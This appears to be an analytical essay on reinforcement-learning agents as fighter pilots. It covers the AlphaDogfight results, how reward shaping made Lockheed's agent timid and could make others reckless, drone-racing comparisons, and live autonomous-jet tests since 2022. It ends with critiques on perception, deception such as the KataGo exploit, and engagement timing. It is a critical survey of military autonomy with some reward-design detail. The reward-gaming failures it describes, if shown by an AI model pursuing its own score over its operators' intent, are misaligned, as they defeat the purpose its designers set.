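*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2023), by Pope, Ide and colleagues, who built Lockheed's entry, describes fights between two simulated F-16s armed only with guns. Each aircraft had a store of "health", which drained whenever the aircraft was inside a narrow cone projecting from its opponent's nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or it dropped below 1,000 feet, a floor that pilots call the hard deck. If neither aircraft lost within five minutes, the fight was a draw.

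At the first event, in November 2019, the agents struggled to fly at all. By January 2020 they were performing manoeuvres that pilots recognised. The pandemic delayed the final, which ran online from 18 to 20 August 2020. On the first day, the teams fought agents that APL had written, including a "zombie" that flew straight and level like a cruise missile. On the second day they fought one another, and the best four went on to a knockout. Heron beat Aurora 17–2, Lockheed beat PhysicsAI 13–2, and Heron won the final 16–4. Over the three days, Heron's agent made 213 kills against other software and was shot down or crashed 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom.

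Heron's agent, Falco, then fought a human pilot known only by his call sign, Banger, who had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and had graduated from the US Air Force's weapons instructor course. Falco won all five fights, and Banger never fired a shot. In the first four, Falco killed him quickly around the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other. In the fifth, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring hard out of Falco's plane of flight, then took the fight down towards the hard deck. This was sensible because Heron's earlier agents had flown into the hard deck in almost half of their defensive situations. But Heron had worked on that fault before the final, and Falco stayed above the hard deck.

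### Why Falco attacked head-on

Falco turned straight towards its opponent, fired from the front or side and veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. US training rules forbid pilots to pass within 500 feet of each other or to take gun shots at angles above 135 degrees (180 degrees is head-on). The simulator imposed neither limit. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, DARPA's programme manager, said in Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI's Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* that both aircraft "were violating routinely". The rules would not bind a pilot in war, but Banger said that years of following them had left him with habits that Falco could exploit.

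Falco's tactics are better explained by their fit with the contest than by the agent's lack of a self-preservation instinct, which the Center for Public Integrity cited as a partial cause. When two aircraft point at each other, each damages the other at the same rate, so the one that aims more steadily wins. Falco aimed extremely well, so it was likely to win a head-on exchange. Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, told Aviation Week that Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many rivals seemed to do so 50 times a second, and that its smoother flight kept opponents inside the cone for longer.

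The contest also left out some of the risks of attacking at close range. A pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage and lose an engine, which is one reason to keep a distance. The rules Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for hitting debris or for a collision. With such penalties, the same training might well have produced an agent that turned away earlier.

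Even without them, the tactic became much riskier against a good opponent. Falco made about 13 kills per loss overall but only four per loss in the final. Most commanders would be very happy with four to one if the aircraft were cheap, but it still means losing one fight in five.

Javorsek himself told Fortune (2020) that the result came with "plenty of caveats and disclaimers". The most important is that Falco had perfect information. The simulator gave it the exact position and motion of both aircraft, while a real jet has to estimate its opponent's from imperfect sensors. The gun was also simplified, which exaggerated the aiming skill that made head-on attacks successful. Real shells take time to arrive, so a pilot has to aim ahead of the target and decide when to fire, but Falco only had to keep the target inside a cone.

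Other conditions helped Banger. He sat in an ordinary chair and felt none of the g-forces his manoeuvres would have caused, his headset showed him where to look when he lost sight of Falco, and he could adapt between fights while the agent could not. The contest is good evidence that software can out-aim an expert when it has the exact position of everything, but weak evidence about how a sensible agent would behave in a real fight.

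Banger told Aviation Week that in combat against a single adversary, he would love to have an autonomous system take the head-on shot for him.

### Lockheed's aggressive and conservative policies

Heron's reward function is not public in any detail, but Lockheed's is, so it is possible to see how particular numbers led to particular risks. The damage that an aircraft did per second while its opponent was in the cone depended on the distance *d* in feet:

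damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500

The damage rate was 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500 feet, so one second of accurate aim at the closer distance did as much damage as four seconds at the farther one. Coming close was also dangerous, because an opponent aiming back did more damage too.

Lockheed's agent contained three separately trained policies, each a complete way of flying. One was trained to get behind the opponent and stay there. The other two, the "aggressive shooter" and the "conservative shooter", were rewarded for aiming at the opponent from any direction, including head-on. These two differed mainly in how a multiplier in the reward changed with distance.

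| Distance | Damage per second | Multiplier, aggressive shooter | Multiplier, conservative shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,900 feet | 0.04 | 2 | 3 |
| 2,500 feet | 0.2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 1,950 feet | 0.42 | 3 | 3 |
| 1,000 feet | 0.8 | 4 | 3 |

The aggressive policy therefore learned to close in for the most damaging shots, even when this exposed it to a counter-attack. The conservative policy tried to stay in a firing position, even if each second of fire did little damage. In defence, the aggressive policy mainly avoided close shots, while the conservative policy avoided shots equally at all distances and so evaded more vigorously.

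A fourth piece of software, the policy selector, chose among the three policies ten times a second. Lockheed trained it with a reward that resembled the contest's scoring, so it learned when to use each policy. The machine pilot could therefore take more or less risk during a fight, although each policy's parameters stayed fixed.

Lockheed's agent also beat the human weapons instructor 5–0. It took some head-on shots but also waited for mistakes that let it gain a better position. An agent evidently did not need to be as aggressive as Falco to beat an expert in this simulator.

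Against Falco, however, Lockheed's agent was too cautious. In most fights in the final, it did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange, though Falco often finished with little health left. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from farther away, so each did less damage. Inside about 800 feet, it seemed to stop attacking and position itself for the next exchange, but the fight often ended before then.

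Pope and colleagues suspect that a training shortcut taught their agent to "allow giving away near victories". To give it more practice at shooting, they had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. A single exchange rarely settled these longer fights, so the agent did better by preparing for the next one. They also hadn't told the agent how much health its opponent had left.

Their published formulas suggest another cause. The reward for hitting the opponent fades at short range, while the penalty for being hit persists until the aircraft are much closer. At 800 feet, the selector gains about 0.09 for accurate aim and loses almost 5 when the opponent aims back. In a head-on exchange at that distance, the agent would lose about 55 times as many points as it gained, although the simulator damaged both aircraft equally. If this is right, Lockheed's agent turned away because staying head-on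 would have lowered its score.

### How rewards go wrong

Lockheed's agent became timid as a side effect of its designers' attempt to make it learn faster. An agent rewarded only for the final result has too little to learn from, so designers add points for intermediate steps such as closing in or lining up a shot. DeMay and colleagues warn that this practice, known as reward shaping, often encourages behaviour that nobody intended.

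Selmonaj and colleagues' attack policy shows how small the difference can be between the reward for pursuing an enemy and the reward for shooting it down. The agent receives up to 0.05 points per time step for a good attacking posture and up to 10 for a kill. As in most such training, future rewards are discounted, here by 0.5% per step. An agent that followed its opponent perfectly and never fired would therefore receive a discounted total of 0.05 / 0.005 = 10 points, the same as for the best possible kill. In practice no agent holds a perfect posture for long, and theirs did learn to shoot. But with a slightly larger posture reward, following the enemy without firing could have scored more than shooting it down.

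Too large a penalty for losses has a similar effect. Untrained agents fly badly and lose most of the fights they start, so a heavily penalized agent may learn to run away before it becomes good enough to benefit from attacking. It then gets no practice that would correct the habit.

An incomplete reward can make a machine pilot reckless. An agent that earns points for every destroyed opponent, and loses few for its own destruction, may learn that ramming works. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) guards against this by giving the success reward only for a missile hit. Team rewards can create a subtler version of the problem. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), the whole team shares the points for kills and losses, which helps aircraft cooperate but can also let the team score higher by sacrificing one of them. Whether that is a fault depends on whether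 the commander would have approved the sacrifice.

Designers can also add limits, but when a limit is written as a penalty, a large enough reward can outweigh it. Lockheed's selector lost about 4 points per step at 1,200 feet, just above the hard deck, and could gain about 5 for accurate fire at a good distance, so chasing an opponent down to that height could still raise its score. In testing, the version that Lockheed entered did not hit the hard deck once in 300 evaluation fights. Still, a penalty offers less assurance than separate software that overrides any command to fly too low, because that software applies the limit regardless of the chance of a kill.

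### What opponents teach

The opponents an agent meets in training also affect how much risk it learns to take. If they all shoot badly, head-on attacks look safe, but if they all shoot well, the agent may become too cautious to exploit a weak opponent. Both finalists therefore trained their agents against varied opponents. Heron used a league of 102 agents with different rewards and ways of flying. Lockheed used 30 opponents as well as copies of its own agent, starting with easy ones and then more often choosing those its agent struggled to beat.

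Lockheed's tests suggest that no single level of aggression is best. Its conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 against the most aggressive agents and 22 against the most defensive. Its aggressive shooter did slightly better against the defensive agents, winning 22 fights compared with 19 against the aggressive ones. The differences are small and one agent belonged to both groups, so this is only weak evidence that caution works better against an opponent who takes chances.

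The training algorithm also affects how much risk an agent takes. Selmonaj and colleagues trained two versions of a "commander", software that chooses when each simulated aircraft should attack, manoeuvre for position or defend. The versions had the same reward and opponents but different training algorithms. In three-against-three fights, one chose to attack 76% of the time and won 90% of its fights, while the other chose to attack 56% of the time and won 88%. To judge how aggressive an agent will be, an air force therefore has to watch what it does and count the aircraft it loses, because its reward function and win rate are not enough.

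### A drone race against a champion

Drone racing allows a rare comparison of how people and machines take risks in real flight. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) raced drones flown by learned policies against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion. Each drone weighed 220 grams and flew three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates, at up to 22 metres per second. A drone that crashed was out of the race, so the share of the course it completed is a rough measure of safety.

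| Average share of race completed | Flying alone | One agent against the champion | Three agents against the champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Human champion | 100% | 53% | 58% |

Schaepper flew safely alone but often crashed when racing others. He said afterwards that falling behind early forces a pilot to take riskier lines to catch up. The recorded flights fit his account, since he was usually behind and his increasingly aggressive attempts to close the gap often ended in a collision with a gate or a loss of control. Geles and colleagues report that the learned policies kept the same safety margins whether they were ahead or behind.

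The evidence about the human pilot in this comparison is more convincing than the evidence about the policies. Schaepper flew only nine races against the agents, but his results match his own explanation. The policies nearly always beat him, so these races provide little evidence of what they would do when losing to a person. The times when one policy trailed another are better evidence, though the opponents were of a kind the policies had met in training. The policies also had more information than Schaepper, because 42 cameras around the arena tracked every drone, while he relied on the view from his own.

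The policies' steadiness also came from their reward, which was mostly for progress through the gates, with a little for race position and a penalty for flying too close to a rival. When Geles and colleagues lowered the weight of that penalty in simulation, the agents flew faster and crashed more. Policies trained alone, with no rivals to avoid, won the most first places in simulated races but also crashed the most. Geles and colleagues concede that these reckless policies might be the better choice if only winning counted.

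Another racing experiment produced an agent that did respond to competition. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) describes agents rewarded mainly for beating their opponent. An agent reached 9.9 metres per second while its rival was still flying, but slowed to a maximum of 8.7 and took a safer line after the rival crashed, because the remaining rewards were guaranteed. A machine can therefore take more or less risk depending on the state of the contest, much as Schaepper did, if its reward makes that worthwhile.

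The reward and the training opponents should shape risk-taking in air combat as they do in drone racing, since Lockheed's agent shows the same effects. The finding that machines are steadier than people carries over much less well. A racing rival gets in the way but does not shoot, and a drone that keeps a generous safety margin still finishes the race. In combat, an opponent who learned that an agent always turned away at a certain distance could exploit that. A pilot losing a dogfight may also be able to leave, whereas a racer who is behind must catch up to win.

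War records show that German fighter pilots took more risks after the armed forces praised a former comrade, which gives some support to the idea that rivalry makes people reckless. No comparable records exist for machine pilots.

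## Do machine pilots keep their advantage in real aircraft?

Machine pilots have no war record, but several have flown real jets since December 2022. Falco beat an F-16 instructor 5–0 in the AlphaDogfight simulator, where it always had its opponent's exact position and its aircraft behaved the same way in every fight. An agent flying a real jet has neither advantage. The live flights show that trained agents can handle a real aircraft. Since 2025, they have also shown that agents can act on data from the aircraft's sensors. The flights provide little evidence of how often the agents would win, because no air force or company involved has published a win rate.

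### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put agents into the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that software could fly it. The programme made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the final month its agents fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The jets started from set positions and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the software off. When DARPA announced the dogfights in April 2024, it said the safety pilots had never needed to do so during a fight, but it did not say who had won.

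The closest thing to a public score came from Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, who flew in the X-62A in May 2024. He said afterwards that the AI had "roughly an even fight" with an experienced pilot. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Browne, Harp and colleagues, 2025) quotes the remark in a critique of autonomous combat aircraft, written by four US Air Force officers with experience in flight testing, stealth fighters and drones.

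If Kendall was right, the machine's advantage had shrunk a good deal since the 5–0 result in 2020. One reason may be that no simulator matches a real aircraft exactly. Another may be safety, because the organisers are unlikely to have allowed the 100-foot passes that Falco relied on with people aboard both jets. But Kendall gave only an impression, with no count of fights, and he spoke months after the 2023 dogfights, so he may have been describing different software.

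The agents also had information that no enemy would give them. Browne and colleagues note that the opposing aircraft sent the X-62A an uninterrupted, high-quality feed of data about itself. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who ran DARPA's follow-on programme until July 2026, told the magazine Aerospace America that agents in the agency's X-62A flights had "perfect" information. With this help the agent only matched its opponent, which suggests that it would have lost more often than it won if it had needed to find the opponent first.

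The Air Force's press release about Kendall's flight overstated what the software did. It said that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls at any point. Browne and colleagues report that the agent was active only in certain parts of the flight. People had to take off, fly to the practice area, set up each dogfight, end it safely, return and land. The Air Force corrected the release after the four officers asked about it.

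### Live tests since 2025

Later tests gave agents less perfect information or harder tasks, though rarely both at once.

| Test | Agent's task | Where its data on the opponent came from | Human role | Numbers released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur in a Gripen E, Sweden, May–June 2025 | Long-range combat, with a crewed Gripen as opponent | The Gripen's own sensors | Safety pilot aboard, who received cues to fire | Three flights |
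| Have Remy, X-62A, autumn 2025 | Dodge a missile | Simulation | Crew of two aboard | About six flights, at least five agents |
| US Navy BQM-177A, December 2025 | Guard an area against two aircraft | Simulation | Simulated crewed fighter gave the orders | Two jets, one event |
| HAVE HEAT, X-62A, April 2026 | Intercept a real T-38 | Live infrared sensor | Crewed test aircraft | 27 intercepts in eight flights |
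| VENOM F-16, announced July 2026 | Fly the aircraft | No opponent reported | Pilot took off, landed and could take control | First autonomous flight |
| FQ-44A pair, October 2026 | Coordinated long-range tactics | Unclear | Operator on the ground | Two jets, one flight |

The last column lists the numbers of flights, aircraft and manoeuvres. These figures show how much testing has taken place, but they don't measure how often an agent wins its fights.

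### Centaur beyond visual range

Helsing, a German defence technology company, trained an agent called Centaur, and the Swedish manufacturer Saab installed it in a Gripen E fighter. Centaur learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent practises against versions of itself. According to Helsing (2025), the test flights took place over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June. Once the pilot switched Centaur on, it took control of the aircraft, used the Gripen's own sensor data to plan its moves and signalled to the pilot when to fire. The pilot could take back control at any time.

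Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports three flights and gives more detail on the last, in which Centaur used sensor data to track a real Gripen D. The testers varied the starting distance and speed, and in some runs they disabled the command-and-control data that a fighter normally receives from outside. This made the task harder because Centaur had to rely more on what its own aircraft could detect. Neither Helsing nor Breaking Defense reports how Centaur performed with or without the outside data.

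Helsing describes Centaur as having "human-level capabilities" but gives no measurement of them. Antoine Bordes, the company's vice president for AI, estimated that the agent on the third flight had the equivalent of around 50 pilot years of practice, acquired in a few hours. His estimate measures the amount of training, not skill, and an agent that trains against copies of itself learns only from what those copies can try.

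Marcus Wandt, Saab's chief innovation officer, is one of the few people who have flown with the Centaur agent. He told reporters it was no longer "a given" that a pilot would win a dogfight against an AI-supported fighter, although some pilots still had a chance. But Saab has a commercial interest in the technology, since it makes the Gripen and owns 5% of Helsing. The tests were also of long-range combat, so they gave Wandt little direct evidence about dogfights.

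### Dodging simulated missiles

Have Remy, a US Air Force project, tested whether skills learned in a simple simulator carry over to a real jet. Students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School worked on missile-evading agents with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced development division. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed made dozens of agents and trained them in deliberately simplified and randomised simulations.

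This technique is called domain randomisation. A simulator contains many settings, written here as *θ*, such as how quickly the aircraft rolls or how tightly the missile turns. Designers who fix each setting at their best estimate may get an agent that exploits small errors in the simulator and fails outside it. With randomisation, the settings change from one simulated flight to the next, and training looks for the policy *π* that does best on average:

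maximise the average of R(π, θ) over the chosen range of θ

Here *R* is the agent's score on one flight. To score well over the whole range, an agent has to use manoeuvres that still work when the designers' estimates are somewhat wrong. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the hope was that the real world would fall within the variations the agents had trained on. The method offers much less protection if real conditions lie outside that range. If the range is very wide, however, the agent may settle for moves that are tolerable throughout it but never excellent.

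The best agents moved up through more realistic simulators, and at least five reached the X-62A for about half a dozen flights over California. After takeoff, the crew used a tablet to choose an agent and a scenario and start the test. The agent then flew the real aircraft against a simulated missile. The crew took over when the aircraft escaped, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

Most of what the agents did was familiar to the pilots, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving, but some of it was not. Wang recalled that one agent, to go left, banked right and pushed the nose away, so that he floated out of his seat before the aircraft dived. Human pilots usually avoid long pushes because they force blood towards the head, which people tolerate badly, but this limit does not apply to the agent. Nobody has reported whether the manoeuvre worked better than a conventional turn.

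Three participants told Aerospace America that they had set out to learn whether the agents could move from simulation to real flight, and that the agents had done so. The participants stressed that the evasion rate was not the aim, and some of the missiles were impossible to escape. Have Remy is therefore good evidence that the training method can produce agents able to maneuver a real F-16 hard, but it doesn't show whether those agents would survive a real missile.

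### Live sensors on the X-62A

In April 2026, during HAVE HEAT, an agent on the X-62A intercepted a real T-38, a two-seat training jet, using an infrared search-and-track pod instead of the opponent's data feed. The pod detects heat and emits nothing. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights.

An infrared sensor is a harder source of information than it may sound. It measures the direction of a target well but doesn't directly measure its distance. The rate at which a target drifts across the view is roughly

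ω = v / r

where *v* is its speed across the line of sight and *r* is its distance. A jet crossing at 200 metres per second from 20 kilometres away drifts at the same rate as one crossing at 400 metres per second from 40 kilometres, about 0.6 degrees per second. To tell them apart, the aircraft has to manoeuvre and compare views, or get the distance from somewhere else. The Air Force has not explained how the X-62A did it, so it is unclear how much of the problem the agent and the pod solved by themselves.

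The Air Force did not say how many attempts produced the 27 intercepts, which makes the figure less informative. Even if the agent never failed, 27 intercepts could not rule out a true failure rate of about 10%, because a system that fails that often would still have roughly a one-in-twenty chance of completing 27 in a row. The calculation also assumes that the 27 runs were typical of what the aircraft would meet in service, but nothing in the announcements suggests that the T-38 tried to escape, dropped flares or hid among other aircraft.

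A companion project, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an agent from an outside supplier and tested rules meant to keep an aircraft within limits set by its operators. Kohler (2026), in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, reports that a radar is the next addition. A radar can measure distance directly, but agents will then have to combine data from two sensors that may disagree.

### An ordinary F-16

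The X-62A is a one-off research aircraft. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme (AIR) is moving the work to standard F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets software fly the jet without changes to the jet's core programs. DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that an AI agent was now flying one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control.

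On the first autonomous flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land, according to Aerospace America. The flight tested the connection between the software and the aircraft, and neither DARPA nor the magazine reports any combat in it. It makes further tests possible, and the plan is to start with dogfights, move to single opponents at growing distances, then to two against two, and finally to four against four, which Valpiani said takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. The agents will use the same sensors as the rest of the F-16 fleet, but their missiles will still be simulated.

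Valpiani called this "a sea change" and said that all earlier DARPA and Air Force research had used some kind of simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. That gives too little credit to HAVE HEAT, which had used a live sensor against a live aircraft three months before. His claim is more convincing if it refers to the full combination of conditions, since no earlier American programme had given agents the sensors, communications and handling of an ordinary fighter together.

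### Flying as a team

Agents that work together have to share targets and avoid collisions as well as fly. On 11 December 2025, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew two jet-powered target drones, BQM-177As, over the U.S. Navy's range at Point Mugu in California. A virtual F/A-18 assigned the drones patrol areas to defend, and two simulated aircraft tried to enter. The Navy's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* (2026) says the drones responded "according to their mission tasking", but gives no score. A Navy official said it was the first time her team had flown a fully autonomous mission "beyond the visual range of the remote-control operator". She meant the operator could not see the drones, so the phrase is not evidence of long-range combat.

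Hivemind then moved to the aircraft the Air Force is buying. In February 2026, after the software's first flight on a YFQ-44A, Shield AI announced in *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril's YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) that it had completed all required test points. A test point is a planned check, such as holding a given speed or responding to a command, so the flight tested how well the software was integrated with the aircraft.

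On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew in formation and practised coordinated air-combat manoeuvres over the Nevada Test and Training Range. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) calls this the first time that two collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) had done so, a claim that *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) attributes to Shield AI. Comoglio adds that an F-22 pilot had directed an FQ-44A some weeks earlier. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) describes the manoeuvres as beyond-visual-range tactics against other aircraft. An automatically generated summary of *FQ-44A Fury* mentions a ground operator who gave general instructions, and lists jamming among the conditions still to be tested.

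Two aircraft can fly a long-range tactic correctly and still lose, because the result also depends on what the opponent notices and how it responds. Usually one jet tries to draw attention or keep track of the target while the other gets into position to shoot. Shield AI announced the tactics but did not give a score.

A larger test was about to begin in December. *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, an exercise in which they were to join crewed fighters in attacking simulated enemy air power. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit was preparing the aircraft for service, expected to learn whether crews come to trust the drones, whether the radio works, and whether the button he presses to say "target" does what it should. Much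 basic integration work therefore remained, as is reasonable before a first exercise.

### Can the agent understand what it detects?

Browne and colleagues argue that results like these provide little evidence about combat. They regard problems with perception, training data and deception as core limitations of the technology that more money and time may not remove.

A fighter pilot's displays sometimes show friendly aircraft as enemies and enemies as friends. They can also show aircraft that don't exist or miss ones that do. Pilots build a picture of the fight from these conflicting sources, and a good pilot notices when the picture stops making sense and looks for more information. The AlphaDogfight agents and the X-62A agents of 2023 didn't have to do this work because they were given the correct picture.

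HAVE HEAT and the third Centaur flight partly answer this objection. In both, the agent acted on sensor data about a real aircraft, so agents can now manoeuvre without the opponent reporting its own position. But following one aircraft is the easiest part of perception, and the testers already knew that the aircraft in front was the target. As far as the published accounts show, neither agent had to pick out an enemy among friendly aircraft and airliners, or recognise a false track.

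The officers' favourite comparison, with self-driving cars, was already out of date when their article appeared. They wrote that Waymo had yet to deploy fully autonomous vehicles successfully, but by then the company was carrying paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Perception on public roads has turned out to be hard but solvable. It is uncertain how far this carries over to air combat, because Waymo's cars drive on mapped streets where almost nobody is trying to make them crash.

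An air force may also not need its agents to handle every part of an attack. In the Australian test, a crewed fighter identified the target and a person authorised the attack, so the MQ-28 only had to get into position and fire. This works as long as the link holds and the people have time to help. A convincing test of the agent itself would use several kinds of aircraft and some false tracks, and the published results would include how often the agent misidentified an aircraft or track and how often it correctly reported that it did not know.

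### Can it train for a war that has not happened?

The second problem is that machine pilots have little real air combat to learn from. By the officers' count, American pilots' last two documented victories over crewed fighters came in 1999 and 2017. Much of the remaining military data is secret, scattered or out of date. Simulated data can cover only what the designers already know about, and machine-learning systems can fail when conditions change even slightly. Browne and colleagues cite a breast cancer detection program whose accuracy fell from 93% to 70% at a different hospital.

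The cancer program learned from a fixed collection of examples, whereas reinforcement learning agents create most of their experience in simulation, so they don't need records of thousands of past battles. But their designers still need data to simulate the enemy accurately, and that data is also scarce.

Browne and colleagues themselves object that randomisation does not account for faulty intelligence or an inventive opponent. Suppose the designers believe that an enemy missile can reach 70 kilometres, and they randomise its range between 60 and 80 in training to be safe. If the missile can really reach 100, the agent will have learned that a distance of 90 kilometres is harmless, and nothing in its training will make it turn away.

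Have Remy shows only that agents trained in a simplified simulation could fly a real jet despite the simulation's inaccuracies about their own aircraft. The missile was simulated in the air as well as on the ground, so the flights could not show what happens when the designers are wrong about the weapon. The VENOM F-16s will also use simulated missiles. HAVE HEAT used a real target, but it was a familiar American one.

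The best public test so far is probably Centaur's, because it used a human opponent, who could do things that did not appear in training. The X-62A dogfights also used a human opponent, and the agent seems to have been competitive. Neither test involved an enemy whose weapons and tactics were unknown to the simulator's builders.

Human pilots depend on the same faulty intelligence, and most of them have never fought another aircraft either. Browne and colleagues reply that people can improvise, while even the most advanced algorithms only "regurgitate training data in complex ways". The left turn in Have Remy that began with a bank to the right is slight evidence against their claim about algorithms, since the pilots did not recognise it as a standard way to evade a missile. But evading a missile is a familiar problem, and it is harder to notice that a problem has changed than to find a new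 way to solve a familiar one.

Software can recover if engineers update it. Bordes told Breaking Defense that the ability to change and update the model was one of the main successes of the Gripen project. If the first aircraft to meet the 100-kilometre missile sends back data before it is lost, engineers could correct the simulator and retrain every agent, perhaps within days. Retraining a whole pilot force would take longer, though a briefing could tell them the new range in a minute. No public test has measured how quickly a retrained agent could pass its safety checks and return to service.

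### Can an enemy fool it?

Deception is the hardest of the three objections to answer, because it does not depend on bad sensors or missing data. Browne and colleagues give several examples. Small stickers made an image-recognition system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign with more than 90% confidence. Changes too slight for a person to notice made radar-image classifiers mislabel military vehicles such as tanks up to 64% of the time. US Marines got past a DARPA surveillance robot by hiding in a cardboard box, turning somersaults and pretending to be trees.

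Their most useful example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human player, lost more than 97% of its games to another program that researchers had trained specifically to find its weaknesses. Human players then learned the trick from those games. Their account is slightly wrong in attributing the 97% to amateurs. The trick is to let KataGo surround a group of stones while surrounding KataGo's stones in turn, a danger the program misjudges until it is too late.

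The Go program KataGo had complete information about the board and an enormous amount of practice against itself, but a determined opponent could still find a weakness in its play. Better infrared pods would not fix that kind of weakness in a machine pilot. Centaur also trained by self-play, so it could have similar weaknesses, although nobody has published evidence that it does.

An enemy would find it harder to discover such a weakness than the researchers did. They could play KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy would see an agent's behaviour only in exercises and battles, unless it stole the software. But once the enemy found a weakness, it could use it against every jet running the same agent. Suppose a trick fools a pilot one time in ten. If four pilots react independently, it will fool all four about once in 10,000 attempts. Four jets with identical software and much the same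 view could all be fooled one time in ten. The difference would be smaller in practice, because pilots share habits and jets see from different angles, but an air force that uses one agent in all its jets takes on this risk.

The 2026 flights provide almost no evidence on this point. The closest was a test of electronic warfare, the use of radio and radar signals to jam, deceive or find an opponent. L3Harris (2026), an American defence company, announced on 16 July that Hivemind had flown its Green Wolf drone without human intervention, responding to threats that another L3Harris system had detected and analysed. The drone was not in air combat, and the company mentions no attempt to trick it, so it may still react to false threats.

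DARPA agrees with its critics about how much is missing. Its *AIR* page lists deceptive effects and uncertain knowledge of the adversary among the subjects earlier research avoided. In DARPA's announcement of the VENOM F-16 flight, Valpiani acknowledged that "many hard questions remain" about whether combat AI can perform well and be trusted in modern war. He disagrees with the four officers about whether those questions have answers.

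The AIR flights could settle part of this question, because Valpiani has said they will expose agents to electronic warfare and deception. How much they settle will depend largely on who plays the opponent. A scripted jammer would test whether the agent can cope with tricks its designers expected. A team of pilots and programmers with access to the agent and several months to look for its weaknesses would be a much better stand-in for an enemy.

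## How much faster does an engagement become?

An agent can react sooner than any pilot, but this does not shorten an engagement in proportion, because most of the time goes to aircraft and missiles flying to where they need to be. The share of time saved depends mainly on distance. Half a second can be a large part of a gun attack but is almost nothing in a long-range missile fight.

Software helps most with the steps that consist of thinking and talking.

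| Step | What mostly sets its length | What software can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | How far the sensors reach | Comparing data from several sensors |
| Identify | How soon good evidence turns up | Checking the evidence once it exists |
| Decide | Thought, discussion and approval | Everything except a person's approval |
| Manoeuvre | The aircraft's speed and turning ability | Choosing the path, but hardly the flying |
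| Shoot | The missile's flight | Picking the moment of launch |
| Assess and leave | The distance to safety | Judging whether the shot worked |

### Half a second at two distances

If two aircraft fly straight at each other, each at 300 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 600 metres every second. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the guns worked at ranges of 500 to 3,000 feet. The aircraft would cross that zone, about 760 metres deep, in roughly 1.3 seconds. They would take about 67 seconds to close from 60 to 20 kilometres.

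An agent could plausibly start to act half a second before a pilot who has to choose among several responses. That is about two-fifths of the gun pass but less than 1% of the long approach.

Even in the gun pass, the damage done depends only loosely on the time saved. Under the AlphaDogfight damage formula, a pilot who starts aiming half a second late loses only about 15% of the damage available in the pass, because the missed shots are the distant, weaker ones, while a pilot who turns away half a second early loses about 63%. So Falco's steady aim and staying close probably mattered more than a quick start.

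If a dogfight continues past the first pass, it brings many more such moments, and a small advantage in each can add up. Remote control also works worst in a dogfight, because a satellite link can add a second or more between the aircraft's sensors detecting something and the aircraft responding to the distant pilot's command. That delay would take up most of a gun pass.

### The time a missile needs

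At long range, the missile's flight sets a minimum that no decision can shorten. Suppose the same two aircraft detect each other at 60 kilometres, and one launches a missile *t* seconds later. The gap at launch is 60 − 0.6*t* kilometres. If the missile averages 1,000 metres per second and the target keeps coming at 300, they close at 1.3 kilometres per second, so the hit comes at

t + (60 − 0.6t) / 1.3 ≈ 46 + 0.54t seconds

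| Launch after detection | Gap at launch | Missile's flight | Hit after detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 seconds | 40 km | 31 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 24 seconds | 46 km | 35 seconds | 59 seconds |
| At once | 60 km | 46 seconds | 46 seconds |

If the aircraft launches its missile nine seconds sooner, the missile hits only five seconds sooner because it has farther to fly. Even an instant decision shortens the total engagement time by little more than a quarter.

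Firing early may also make a hit less likely. Real missiles burn their fuel quickly and then slow down, so one fired from 60 kilometres arrives with less speed to follow a turning target than one fired from closer in. If the target turns and flees at the moment of launch, a missile fired from 40 kilometres needs 57 seconds to catch it, and may never catch it at all. An agent that can decide immediately will therefore often do better by waiting.

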